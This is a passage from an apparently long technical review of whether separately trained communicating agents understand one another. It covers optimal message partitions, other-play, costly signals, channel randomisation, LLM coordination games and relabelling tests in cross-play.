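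If the last item moves from 5 to 2, grouping 0 with 1 still gives an average loss of 0.17, but so does grouping 1 with 2. Two runs can therefore both play optimally and still differ in their boundaries as well as their labels. If a sender that groups 0 with 1 is paired with a receiver trained to group 1 with 2, the best dictionary leaves an average loss of 0.42, two and a half times the loss of each original pair.

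If the first two items are at 0 and 1 and the third is somewhere to their right, the tie occurs only when the third is at exactly 2. Exact ties are rare among items at arbitrary positions but common in the evenly spaced, symmetrical worlds that researchers often build for experiments. Near ties are also a problem, because a pair of agents that learns slightly imperfectly could settle on either partition. With the third item at 2.1, for example, the better partition has an error of 0.17 and the other 0.20.

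The best partition also depends on how often each item comes up. Merging two items with probabilities p and q at a distance d costs

pq / (p + q) × d²

With three equally likely items, pq / (p + q) is 1/6, which gives the losses in the table. If the item at 5 came up in fewer than one round in 63, and 0 and 1 were equally common, grouping 5 with 1 would give the smallest loss. Two runs with the same items in different proportions could therefore each find its own best protocol and disagree about the categories. The information bottleneck, a formal trade-off between how simple a category system is and how informative it is to the listener, extends this reasoning to large vocabularies such as colour names.

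### When all the best protocols are relabellings of one another

Chauhan and Bera turned the argument from scarcity into a theorem. It covers tasks in which one agent knows something that another needs, and sends it a limited number of bits at each step. All the optimal protocols are relabellings of one another if the following conditions hold:

- The message budget is smaller than the agents would need to do as well as they possibly could.
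- The tasks are varied enough that merging two of the protocol's categories always costs at least some fixed amount.
- Different partitions never earn exactly the same reward, and agents gain nothing by mixing several protocols at random.
- Everything is finite, every situation can arise, messages arrive intact, and both agents know the rules and the probabilities.

The proof first shows that every optimal sender is deterministic, meaning it always sends the same message in the same situation. There are only finitely many deterministic protocols, and a protocol's reward depends only on its partition, because swapping symbols doesn't change the reward. If there are no ties, one partition earns the highest reward. Every optimal protocol has that partition, so the optimal protocols can differ only in their labels.

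In tasks with several steps, the dictionary that translates one run's code into another's may have to change with the context. Suppose that a sender guides a vehicle over three steps with two messages, one for left and one for right, and that both agents can see a clock. The sender could use X for left at the first two steps and Y for left at the third, and a receiver trained with it would do just as well as with a constant code. Each step allows two assignments of X and Y, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible codes. A fixed dictionary can only swap X and Y at every step or at none, so it can translate each code into only one other. A separate dictionary for each step can translate any of the eight into any other. Referential games usually have one step, in which case a fixed dictionary is enough.

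Ties explain an oddity in the small game that Chauhan and Bera solved exactly, in which the best protocols formed one family of relabellings with two or four messages but two families with three:

| Messages | Bits per message | Best possible reward | Budget too small? | Families of best protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.950 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 1.585 | 0.975 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 1.000 | No, exactly enough | 1 |

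Scarcity alone was therefore not enough, since messages were still scarce with three of them. Chauhan and Bera attribute the failure to symmetry, which makes two different partitions equally good. The theorem doesn't cover four messages, because the budget is no longer too small, but that case still produced a single family.

Suppose four equally likely items lie at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, and the loss is squared error. With two messages, the best partition is {0, 1} and {5, 6}. With three, the sender can separate either close pair but not both, and the two choices are equally accurate. The third message therefore improves accuracy but also allows separate runs to learn different categories. With four, every item gets its own message. If the last item moves from 6 to 6.5, the best three-message partition is {0, 1}, {5} and {6.5}, because merging 5 and 6.5 would add more error than merging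 0 and 1.

Chauhan and Bera also proved that the best messages group situations by what the receiver should do about them, which may not match how similar they look to the sender. In one small family of tasks, the best code earned a reward of 1.0. A code that described the sender's observation as accurately as possible with the same number of bits earned 0.906, losing 47% of the benefit of communicating. This agrees with the pixel game. There is reason to expect separate runs to share a partition if their receivers have the same job, but that reason may not hold if the job changes.

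### Similar representations and shared codes

Research on large neural networks suggests that different learners represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in design, training data or type of input. For instance, if a vision network represents two pictures as similar, a language network tends to represent their captions as similar.

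Later work has narrowed this claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures of similarity rise as networks get deeper or wider, whether or not the networks have more in common. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that randomly permuted data would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare whole representations at once. It remained in measures of whether two networks give an item the same nearest neighbours, although the networks did not agree on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in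 what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

Two networks can agree on how close items are relative to one another and still form different categories. Suppose one network places four items at 0, 1, 5 and 6.5, and another places the same items at 0, 1.5, 5 and 6. For every item, both networks rank the other three in the same order of closeness. But if each sender has three messages and merges the two items that its own network places closest together, the first will merge the first two items and the second will merge the last two. Relabelling the messages can't make these partitions match. A reward that penalised one of the mergers more heavily could still push both senders towards the same partition, but the agreement would then come from the game's reward.

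Two runs could have identical distances between their representations and still use different labels. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, distinguish similarity, in which two sets of representations have the same shape, from alignment, in which they also use the same coordinates. They built pairs of artificial languages that share their abstract structure but differ in vocabulary and low-level grammar. Networks trained separately, one on each language, represented a sentence and its translation in similar ways, especially in their middle layers.

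They then trained single networks on both languages. To test for alignment, they fitted a simple decoder to read an abstract feature of a sentence from the network's representations of one language, then applied it unchanged to the other. This worked only if the training data included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. When mixed sentences were half as common, the network needed about twice as much data. With no mixed sentences, more data made the representations of the two languages similar in shape but hardly improved the decoder's performance on the second language.

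No shared experience links the symbols of two separately trained pairs of agents. A receiver gets only a symbol, not the sender's internal representation, and its own training determined what that symbol means. Even networks that represent the world in the same way would need some means of learning that one run's X means the same as the other's Y.

Connecting the networks directly also takes extra training. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) joined layers from two networks that predict what will happen next in simulated environments such as a maze or a pushing task. They froze both and trained a small adapter between them. Several of the combinations still planned well, but the adapter had to learn the translation from examples, which zero-shot communication does not allow.

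### Whether learners reach the best protocol

The three-item example and the theorem are about the best possible protocols, but agents in a run may stop at a worse one. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved, for example, that urn learners can get stuck with an imperfect code. Different runs could stop at different imperfect partitions even if only one partition is best.

Chauhan and Bera measured how far learned codes fall short of a hand-written one in a simulation where two robot arms carry a bar to a target that only one of them can see. The arm that sees the target can send one of four symbols at each step. With the hand-written code, the arms succeeded in 94% of attempts, averaged over 25 seeds. With a learned code they succeeded in 56%, compared with 49% when they could not communicate, a difference within the noise. Four symbols were enough for the hand-written code, so the learners had failed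 to find a good way to use them. A different learning method raised success to 69%, still far below the hand-written code.

To find out where learning failed, Chauhan and Bera started new runs with a receiver that had already learned to respond to the hand-written code and a sender that had to learn from scratch. Success rose to 86%, with improvement on 16 of the 25 seeds. The sender could evidently learn a useful code when the receiver already knew one. Part of the gain may have come from the movement skills these runs inherited for both arms, or from having twice as much training in total. The result still suggests that the hard part is getting a protocol started, when neither agent yet has a reason to attend to the other.

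High success does not guarantee the best partition either. With items at 0, 1 and 5, a sender that always uses the same message for the same item can get its average loss below 2.67 only by grouping 0 with 1, so we can infer a pair's categories from its score long before it plays perfectly. If the last item is at 2.1 instead, the loss must fall below 0.20 before we can infer this grouping, and the lowest possible loss is 0.17. Larger games are likely to have many partitions that are almost equally good. The agents of Lazaridou and colleagues won most rounds with only 31 messages for several hundred concepts, and many other ways of forming 31 groups might have done about as well. In Chauhan and Bera's own cross-play test, relabelling recovered little of the success that agents lost with strangers. The claim that separate runs share categories therefore needs evidence that learners get close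 enough to the optimum to use the best partition.

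## The view that training can be arranged so that strangers understand each other

Even if agents from separate runs share the same categories, a receiver still has to know which message stands for which category. Ordinary training does not ensure that separate runs agree on this. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), for example, trained agents on the same task from ten seeds, and no two runs arrived at the same mapping from tokens to states. Some researchers therefore look for training methods that lead separate runs to the same protocol, or that teach agents to work one out when they meet.

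### Zero-shot coordination and other-play

Hu and colleagues named this problem zero-shot coordination. In their setting, several designers build agents that must work together in games nobody can foresee. The designers cannot compare their agents' strategies beforehand, but they can agree on a general learning rule, and the problem is to find the best rule. Self-driving cars from different firms are in this position when they meet on the road.

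People often solve such problems with focal points. Two friends who lose each other in New York can guess where to meet because they share knowledge about the city. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that states and actions have no meaningful names. Their agents can use only the structure of the game, such as which actions earn higher rewards.

Their learning rule is other-play. It requires a list of the game's symmetries, which are the ways of renaming its states, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. During training, each agent plays with a partner whose view of the game has a random renaming from this list. The agent tries to maximise

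other-play score = the average, over all symmetries φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' strategies, φ(π₂) is the second strategy after renaming, and J is the resulting reward.

Suppose one of the ten levers from the earlier example pays 0.9 and the other nine pay 1. After ordinary training, each agent settles on one of the nine, so strangers match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Other-play randomly shuffles the partner's choice among these nine interchangeable levers, so choosing one of them earns only 0.11 on average in training too. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent and is never shuffled, so every agent trained with other-play chooses it, and strangers earn 0.9.

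Hu and colleagues proved that the other-play score, where one player gets a random renaming, equals the score when both players get independent random renamings. This holds because renaming everything in the same way for both players changes nothing. Two separate training runs that break every tie by chance are in the same position as two players with independent renamings, so other-play trains agents to play with strangers.

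Training agents to coordinate however their actions are named can still leave more than one best strategy. Treutlein and colleagues describe a lever game with two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice before they choose again and lose a point if they differ. If they match in the first round, they can either both repeat their choice or both switch. Neither rule mentions a particular lever, so both work however the levers are named. An agent that learned to repeat will then fail to match one that learned to switch.

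Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they spend a limited stock of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers. Renaming the colours leaves the game unchanged, so these renamings served as the symmetries. For each method, they trained twelve agents with four network designs and three seeds per design:

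| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary, plus practice at judging one's own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained in the ordinary way had developed private codes. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed most of these codes while barely lowering scores in self-play. Twenty members of a board-game club scored 15.75 on average with an other-play agent, compared with 9.15 with an ordinary one.

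### Why free messages defeat other-play

Unlike the symbols in a referential game, a Hanabi hint has a literal meaning: it identifies which cards are blue or which are threes, whoever gives it.

If a game has n symbols and no penalty for sending any of them, every permutation of the symbols is a symmetry of the game, so other-play permutes them at random between sender and receiver. Whatever symbol the sender chooses, the receiver gets each of the n symbols with probability 1/n. The message therefore carries no information, and the receiver's best strategy is to always name the most common target. If all targets are equally common, strangers score at chance, which is also what the permutation argument predicts for strangers after ordinary training. Other-play also prevents partners in the same run from communicating.

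Other methods that discourage private conventions have the same limit. Off-belief learning first trains agents to read past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, which leaves only their literal content. Agents at later levels can infer more from them. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much less often played cards fail in Hanabi than the literal content of the hints would predict. The difference was 1.57 percentage points at the first level and 21.68 at the fifth, compared with 26.16 for people from an online Hanabi community that teaches its conventions. First-level agents can manage with almost no conventions because Hanabi's hints are informative in themselves. In a referential game whose symbols have no preset meaning, such agents would learn nothing from a message.

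*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) links a compatible outcome to a simpler cause, the bonus for varied output that most training methods already include. With a large enough bonus, agents treat symmetric options alike. Wolski and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the bonus's size can meaningfully change cross-play scores. But a sender that treated all free symbols alike would send each of them equally often for every target, so its messages would again convey nothing.

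So strangers need a signal that each can interpret without the other's help. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses attention as that signal. Its agents must pick the same card without talking, but each can observe what the other is attending to. For agents that do send messages, researchers have tried penalizing some messages more than others, letting the agents settle on a code when they meet, and giving the messages positions in a shared space.

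### Unequal costs and frequencies

An earlier section noted that strangers could agree on a code if messages took different amounts of effort and some meanings were more common than others. Suppose that a sender has three intents to convey (an intent is the meaning a sender must get across), with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three messages that cost 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to give each intent its own message:

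| Cost of the message for the intents with probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.7 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.5 |

All six codes convey the intents perfectly, but only one has the lowest average cost. The same holds for any number of intents. Take two intents with probabilities p > q and two messages with costs c < d. Giving the lower-cost message to the rarer intent raises the average cost by (p − q)(d − c), so the best code gives lower-cost messages to more frequent intents.

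If all three intents have probability 1/3, every code has an average cost of (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, so none is favoured. There is also no favoured code if the intents differ in frequency but the messages all have the same cost. In both cases, one factor in (p − q)(d − c) is zero.

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, used this idea in a referential game with gestures. The sender gets an intent, such as "yes" or "come here", and moves a simulated robot arm with four joints for five steps. The receiver observes the movement, with some noise, and guesses the intent. Training penalises the energy of the movement. The intents follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common intent occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

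They first tested the idea in a simple game without the arm, with five intents and ten actions that each had a different cost. Five separately trained pairs reached 97% in self-play with or without the energy penalty. In cross-play, they scored 15% without the penalty and 58% with it, modestly above the 44% they would get by always naming the most common intent. Scores varied widely from pair to pair.

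With the arm, receivers failed to understand senders from other runs. Bullard and colleagues then trained a new receiver, called an observer, on several finished senders and tested it on senders that it had never encountered. Some observers got the whole movement as input, and others got only one number, the energy it used:

| Number of intents | Always naming the most common intent | Observer given the whole movement | Observer given only the energy |
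|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 75% | 97% |
| 5 | 44% | 37% | 76% |
| 10 | 34% | 30% | 61% |

The senders had evidently matched energy to frequency in similar ways, since an observer could interpret signals from unfamiliar senders using the energy alone. But the researchers had to tell the observer which feature mattered, and it had already practised on other senders, so this was an easier test than having two strangers communicate for the first time.

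The senders also ordered their rarer intents unreliably. In the game with five intents, the most common one almost always kept the lowest energy, while the fourth and fifth kept changing places. Under the formula, swapping the two most common intents wastes (0.44 − 0.22) times the difference in energy, but swapping the two rarest wastes only (0.11 − 0.09) times the difference, about a tenth as much, so learners get very little feedback about the rare intents. Bullard and colleagues tried training the senders to save energy before teaching them to communicate. This raised the score of observers given whole movements from 30% to 56% with ten intents, but it did not help consistently elsewhere.

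### Finding out which messages are interchangeable

When two gestures take the same energy, training agents to save energy does not determine which gesture goes with which intent. If separate runs match them differently, agents from those runs will confuse the two intents. Other-play can prevent this, but only if someone supplies a list of the game's symmetries, and finding all of them is computationally hard in general.

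*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, which several of the same researchers published in 2021, finds the symmetries that matter by comparing separately trained agents. The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with an empty list of symmetries, so that the first round is ordinary training.
2. Train several pairs separately, using other-play with the symmetries on the list.
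3. Compare every two of the resulting protocols and search for a renaming that turns one into the other. If a renaming makes them nearly identical, add it to the list.
4. If cross-play scores are still well below self-play scores, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose one run uses gesture 5 for an intent and another uses gesture 7, which takes the same energy. Step 3 identifies the two gestures as interchangeable. The next round of training swaps them at random between sender and receiver, so the receiver learns to give both the same meaning. The method relies on equivalent solutions being equally likely to arise, so that comparing enough runs will reveal them.

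The researchers tested it with five intents in a Zipf distribution and 17 actions. One action was the cheapest, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with the same cost within each group. They averaged the results over ten pairs:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 24% |
| Ordinary, keeping only the best tenth of runs | 96% | 57% |
| Other-play, with the symmetries supplied | 93% | 93% |
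| Quasi-equivalence discovery | 93% | 93% |

The algorithm did as well as other-play with the correct symmetries. In an easier version, where each of ten actions had its own cost, ordinary training gave only 42% in cross-play, but keeping the best tenth of runs raised this to 96%. A designer can select runs by their self-play scores without contacting anyone. This selection was enough for strangers to understand each other when there was a single best protocol, and the earlier failures came from runs that had stopped at worse protocols.

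They then removed the costs, the unequal frequencies, or both from the version with 17 actions. These are the cross-play scores:

| | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most common intent | 20% | 44% |
| Free messages | 20% | 27% |
| Costly messages | 20% | 93% |

Only the combination worked, as expected from the arithmetic. The 27% success rate is close to the 28% a receiver would get by ignoring the message and guessing each intent as often as it occurs.

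Treating messages as interchangeable reduces the number of messages that strangers can use. The 17 actions became five usable signals, one for each level of cost, which happened to be exactly enough for five intents. Suppose instead that the three messages in the worked example cost 1, 2 and 2. In ordinary training, every run gives the lowest-cost message to the most common intent but assigns the other two at random. Half of all pairs of strangers then understand each other perfectly, and the rest succeed on 60% of rounds, for an average of 80%. With other-play, the two equal-cost messages count as one, so the sender has two signals for three intents. Strangers can then succeed on at most 90% of rounds, by giving up on the rarest intent. That is better than 80%, but partners from the same ordinary training run could have reached 100%.

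The 2021 experiment used single-layer networks and computed the learning signal exactly, so its runs came close to the best protocol. The researchers warn that poor protocols could cause the algorithm to record false symmetries and make cross-play worse. This is a serious risk in harder tasks. In Chauhan and Bera's ground-vehicle simulation, the best relabelling they could construct still left at least 77% of the gap between self-play and cross-play. They attribute this to learned protocols that fall short of the optimum in different ways.

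*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the approach to a wider class of symmetries, namely any renaming that preserves the agents' expected reward. The agents learn these renamings by interacting with the game, and other-play with them gave much better cross-play than other-play with the exact symmetries alone. The method considers only one-to-one renamings of actions and observations, and it depends heavily on the quality of the agents it learns them from.

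### Settling on a code during the first meeting

Strangers could also start without a shared code and agree on one when they meet. Most referential games don't allow this, because the sender gets one message and the receiver must answer immediately. Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, designed a game that gives them time to do so.

One agent is the teacher and the other the student. There are three possible observations and five symbols. In the first phase, both agents see the three observations one after another, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. Then the teacher alone sees one of the observations again and sends a symbol, and the student must guess the observation.

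Suppose the teacher sends symbols 4, 2 and 5 with observations A, B and C respectively, and then sends 2 alone. A student that remembers the first phase will answer B, whatever code its former partners used. The student learns the code during the meeting, so neither network needs the weight changes that fine-tuning with a new partner would involve.

Ordinary training does not produce this skill. Agents from six runs played perfectly with their training partners but scored only 39% with strangers, where guessing gives 33%. A fixed code stored in the weights was enough to earn the reward, so the students had no reason to pay attention to the first phase. Cope and Schoots tried two ways of making fixed codes unreliable:

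- Message mutation replaces each symbol in the first phase, with some probability, by one that the teacher has not yet used. The student has to notice the replacement, and so does the teacher if it is to send the right symbol at the end.
- Channel permutation shuffles all the symbols between teacher and student, with a new shuffle for each game that stays the same throughout the game.

Strangers scored 98% after training with a mutation probability of 0.3 and 96% after training with permutation. With a mutation probability of 1, they scored only 49%, because the random replacements always produced distinct symbols and the teacher never learned to choose distinct ones itself. Permutation has no probability to tune, but training took longer.

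Cope and Schoots had a scripted partner set a random code in the first phase, then replaced the partner with a trained teacher for the last message. Teachers trained with mutation usually followed the new code. Teachers trained with permutation could start a code but not take over another agent's. They ignored the partner's code and used their own, because their own symbols had always had consistent effects within a game.

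Cope and Schoots (2021) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, an earlier version of this work, that permuting all the symbols is a form of other-play. Other-play doesn't help when the sender has one free message, but here it produces near-perfect understanding, because shuffling the symbols destroys their identities without affecting whether two of them are the same. So the student can always tell that the last symbol is the one that came with B.

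The agents still need a rule for using that fact, and they could use more than one. The last symbol could mean the observation that came after B, for instance. This rule also works under every shuffle and would earn the same reward, just as "repeat" and "switch" do in the lever game of Treutlein and colleagues. The 96% score implies that nearly all the runs learned the plain rule, probably because it is the easiest for such networks to find. With mutation, the designers built the plain rule into the training signal, which penalises a student for any other reading.

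These results come from a game with three observations. A larger vocabulary would need a longer first phase, and the method requires both agents to observe the same things while they set up the code.

### Messages with positions in a space

Networks usually represent separate symbols so that each is equally different from all the others. Knowing what nine of ten symbols mean then doesn't help an agent interpret the tenth, except by ruling out nine meanings. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021), agents still choose from a fixed set of tokens, but each token is a point in a continuous space, and the agents learn where to place it.

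In one task, a speaker told a listener over a noisy channel which of nine landmarks to go to. The landmarks stood in three clusters. The tokens for neighbouring landmarks moved close together, so a garbled message usually led the listener to a landmark near the right one. In another task, a listener given a point halfway between two tokens often went to a place halfway between the two destinations.

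They also tested understanding of new meanings and new partners. In a game with photographs from ten classes of animals and vehicles, they left out one animal and one vehicle during training and did this for every possible choice of the two, with five teams each. A hundred labelled examples tied the agents' messages to numerical representations of English words. The listener then had to choose between two images, so guessing would give 50%:

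- With captions written by people for familiar classes, listeners chose correctly 70% of the time.
- With captions for the two classes left out, they chose correctly 56% of the time.
- With the plain class names for the two classes left out, they scored 58%, against 50% for agents with ordinary symbols.

People acted as listeners for agents that had developed their tokens without any English examples. They saw a map of the ten tokens, eight of them labelled, and chose which of two images an unlabelled token referred to. They were right 70% of the time. Most of the meaning came from the labels, but the token's position let them work out the rest.

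The gains on unfamiliar classes are small, and the new partners were people rather than agents from other runs. Two runs might learn the same arrangement of tokens in different orientations, so a listener from one would still misread speakers from the other. But the shared arrangement would make translation much easier. If six tokens are ordered from the lightest shade to the darkest, strangers need only find out which end is light, which leaves two possible dictionaries instead of the 720 for six unrelated symbols. The sketches that Kim's agents exchange also differ from one another in more than their names.

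### Agents that already share a language

Most recent work on zero-shot coordination is about coordinating with new partners in general, and messages are only one part of that. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that many methods train agents with a wide variety of partners, yet the agents still often fail with new ones. Their method instead varies the situations agents train in, by blocking off parts of the environment.

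Unlike the agents of 2020 and 2021, language models have all learned what words mean, which in principle gives them focal points. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models from different companies can use them. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal.

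If two strangers are equally likely to pair the light with either animal, signalling earns nothing on average, while removing the wall always earns 5. The models still tended to signal, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each described its own choice as natural. Some models reasoned from alphabetical order, and others treated off and on as 0 and 1. The alphabetical order of the two animals reverses in German, where "Hund" comes before "Katze".

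Meaningful names helped when they suggested only one code. In a small version of Hanabi, programs that the models wrote separately matched A with 1 and C with 2 and scored almost perfectly together. Methods such as other-play cannot use names and would have earned a safer but lower reward. In another version, the same matching conflicted with a code that earned a higher reward, and cross-play scores fell because some programs used the matching and others used the higher-reward code.

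Hayler and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the learning rule that designers agree on in advance. They give every model a short instruction to avoid any signal that it could replace with an equivalent one. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall, and failure rates fell in six of nine games for one model and in five for another. The instruction also made the models too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games where partners could establish a convention as they played.

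### Shared designers or a shared world

Agents trained by these methods may understand each other because their designers gave them the same instructions. In the 2021 test of quasi-equivalence discovery, every pair had the same list of energy values for actions, the same frequencies and the same penalty for using energy. In the easier version, an action's energy value was its position in the list. Such agreement is weak evidence about whether independent learners converge, because the designers had already coordinated.

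Wolski and colleagues' comparison of implementations addresses only part of this worry, because all the agents used other-play on top of the same basic learning method, and the designers are supposed to agree on those choices. Wolski and colleagues leave aside the separate problem of whether agents trained with different methods can cooperate.

Bullard and colleagues reply by distinguishing energy from other penalties. A bonus for varied behaviour is a designer's choice, whereas every agent with a body spends energy when it moves, and all of them can know this. How often people need to say "yes" or "come here" is also a fact about the world. Two designers who measured energy use and these frequencies separately could get the same values, and their agents would then agree because their training reflected the same facts.

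This reply holds only to the extent that the measurements agree, and small disagreements can matter a great deal. Suppose two robots use the three messages from the worked example, but one has a differently built arm, so its first two gestures cost 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 2. Each robot finds its own lowest-cost code, and the two codes swap the gestures for the two most common intents. The robots then understand each other only on the rarest intent, which comes up 10% of the time. Robots with the same arm would fail in the same way if the two most common intents changed places between the homes they were trained in. Rare intents are the hardest to rank. A designer would need well over a thousand observations to order two intents with probabilities 0.11 and 0.09 correctly 95% of the time.

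The strength of the energy penalty matters less. Suppose a success earns 1 point and the penalty is w times the energy the message uses. If w is below 0.5, the best code gives each of the three intents its own message. If w is between 0.5 and 1, the best code uses the lowest-energy message for both the most common intent and the rarest. A sender trained with the stronger penalty would still succeed with a receiver trained with the weaker one on 90% of rounds.

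Energy penalties and intent frequencies also determine only which message stands for which intent. Each of these experiments began with a list of intents and enough messages for each intent to have its own, so the agents never had to decide which meanings to group together. The runs shared the same environment, and in Bullard and colleagues' experiments all senders had the same arm and the same intent frequencies. A direct test would give each run a slightly different body, its own sample of intents and its own energy penalty, and measure how quickly cross-play performance falls as these differences grow.

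## Does relabelling the messages restore understanding between runs?

After ordinary training, agents from separate runs mostly fail to understand each other. Each run may have invented an arbitrary code, or the runs may share categories but label them differently. Relabelling the messages can help distinguish these explanations. If only the labels differ, the best permutation of symbols should let agents from separate runs communicate as well as agents from the same run.

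### Six hundred pairs of strangers

Chauhan and Bera ran this test on their simulated aerial observer and ground vehicle. The goal lies near the centre of one of four sectors evenly spaced around a circle. The observer knows which sector it is, but the vehicle can sense the goal only within 0.7 metres. An episode lasts at most four seconds, divided into 160 steps. At each step the observer sends one of four symbols (2 bits), and the vehicle decides how to drive.

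Two bits are just enough to name one of four sectors, and a hand-written sender that names the goal's sector succeeded in 99.9% of episodes. Without messages, the scripted vehicle succeeded in 24.2%, because it has to guess a sector and has time to try only one.

Chauhan and Bera trained 25 pairs from different seeds and tested each sender with the receivers from the other 24 runs, for a total of 600 combinations. Success was 98.0% in self-play and 14.4% in cross-play. The cross-play rate was lower than the rate with no messages, and lower than the roughly 25% that the permutation argument predicts for simple sector names.

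Chauhan and Bera estimated their dictionaries by comparing the symbols that two runs' senders used at matching moments. They fitted one dictionary for the whole episode and, as an alternative, a separate dictionary for each of four contexts, because their theorem about optimal protocols allows labels to change with the context. The shuffled alignment served as a control. The last column below converts each recovered share of the 83.6-point gap into an approximate success rate:

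| Translation | Share of the gap recovered | 95% interval | Approximate success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 14% |
| One dictionary for the whole episode | 17.3% | 12.6–22.6% | 29% |
| A dictionary for each context | 14.7% | 10.2–19.6% | 27% |
| Shuffled control | 8.6% | 3.9–13.7% | 22% |

With the best dictionary, agents from different runs succeeded only a few points more often than a vehicle with no messages. The shuffled control gained half as much, so at most about 7 points of the improvement can be attributed to translation, and even that is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Chauhan and Bera calculated the intervals by resampling whole runs, because each run takes part in 48 pairs and the 600 scores are therefore not independent.

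### What the symbols carried

To find out what the symbols encoded, Chauhan and Bera tested how well the current symbol predicted various facts, such as the goal's sector. For each fact and each run, they built the best lookup table from symbols to answers and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. Knowing the symbol raised accuracy by 17.6 percentage points for the goal's sector and by 16.7 points for the direction in which the vehicle had to steer. The symbol also gave a little information about distance and elapsed time.

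A single dictionary may fail to translate such mixtures. For example, one sender might name the sector, with a symbol each for north, east, south and west, while another sends a steering instruction of ahead, right, back or left. While the vehicle faces north, "right" corresponds to "east". Once it faces east, the first sender still sends "east" but the second switches to "ahead". Both codes guide the vehicle to the goal with four symbols, yet no fixed dictionary translates one into the other. A separate dictionary for each heading would, so a test that allows for context also depends on choosing the right contexts.

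Chauhan and Bera also fitted a decoder that guesses the sector from one run's symbols, then applied it to other runs:

| Method of guessing the sector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decoder on its own run | 53.5% |
| Decoder on another run, no translation | 27.1% |
| Decoder on another run, after alignment | 41.6% |
| Always naming the most common sector | 44.5% |

They conclude that each run's code carries the sector and that no other run can read it. But the decoder is weak. Even on its own run, it beat always guessing the most common answer by only 9 points, so it had little advantage to lose when applied to another run. The rise from 27.1% to 41.6% is not good evidence of translation either, because a dictionary that only matched the two runs' most frequent symbols could push the score towards 44.5%.

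### Two nearly empty contexts

Chauhan and Bera do not count the result as evidence against their theorem. An episode ends when the vehicle reaches its goal, so very few lasted into the later contexts. On average, the four contexts held 1,270.5, 484.5, 8.8 and 1.6 matched steps. The last two had too few steps to choose reliably among 24 permutations. They argue that the dictionaries for these two contexts were fitted to noise, which would explain why separate dictionaries recovered slightly less than a single one. A second way of dividing the episodes into contexts had the same problem.

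This explains why the two methods differed but not why both failed. The single dictionary used all the steps and still recovered only 17% of the gap. More than 99% of the matched steps were also in the first two contexts. Partners who had trained together had almost always reached the goal by then, so correct dictionaries for those two contexts should have got strangers there too.

A better reason not to reject the theorem is that the task probably doesn't meet its conditions. The theorem requires a message budget too small for the best possible performance, but the hand-written sender was almost perfect with 2 bits. It also assumes that different partitions never earn exactly the same reward, but here naming sectors may work about as well as giving steering instructions. And it is about optimal protocols, while a protocol with a 98% success rate may not be optimal. The experiment is therefore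 better evidence about ordinary training than about the theorem. In this task, runs that learned to communicate almost perfectly ended up with codes that differed in more than their labels. All 25 runs used the same learning algorithm, so other learners might produce codes that are easier to match.

### Equal success with different structure

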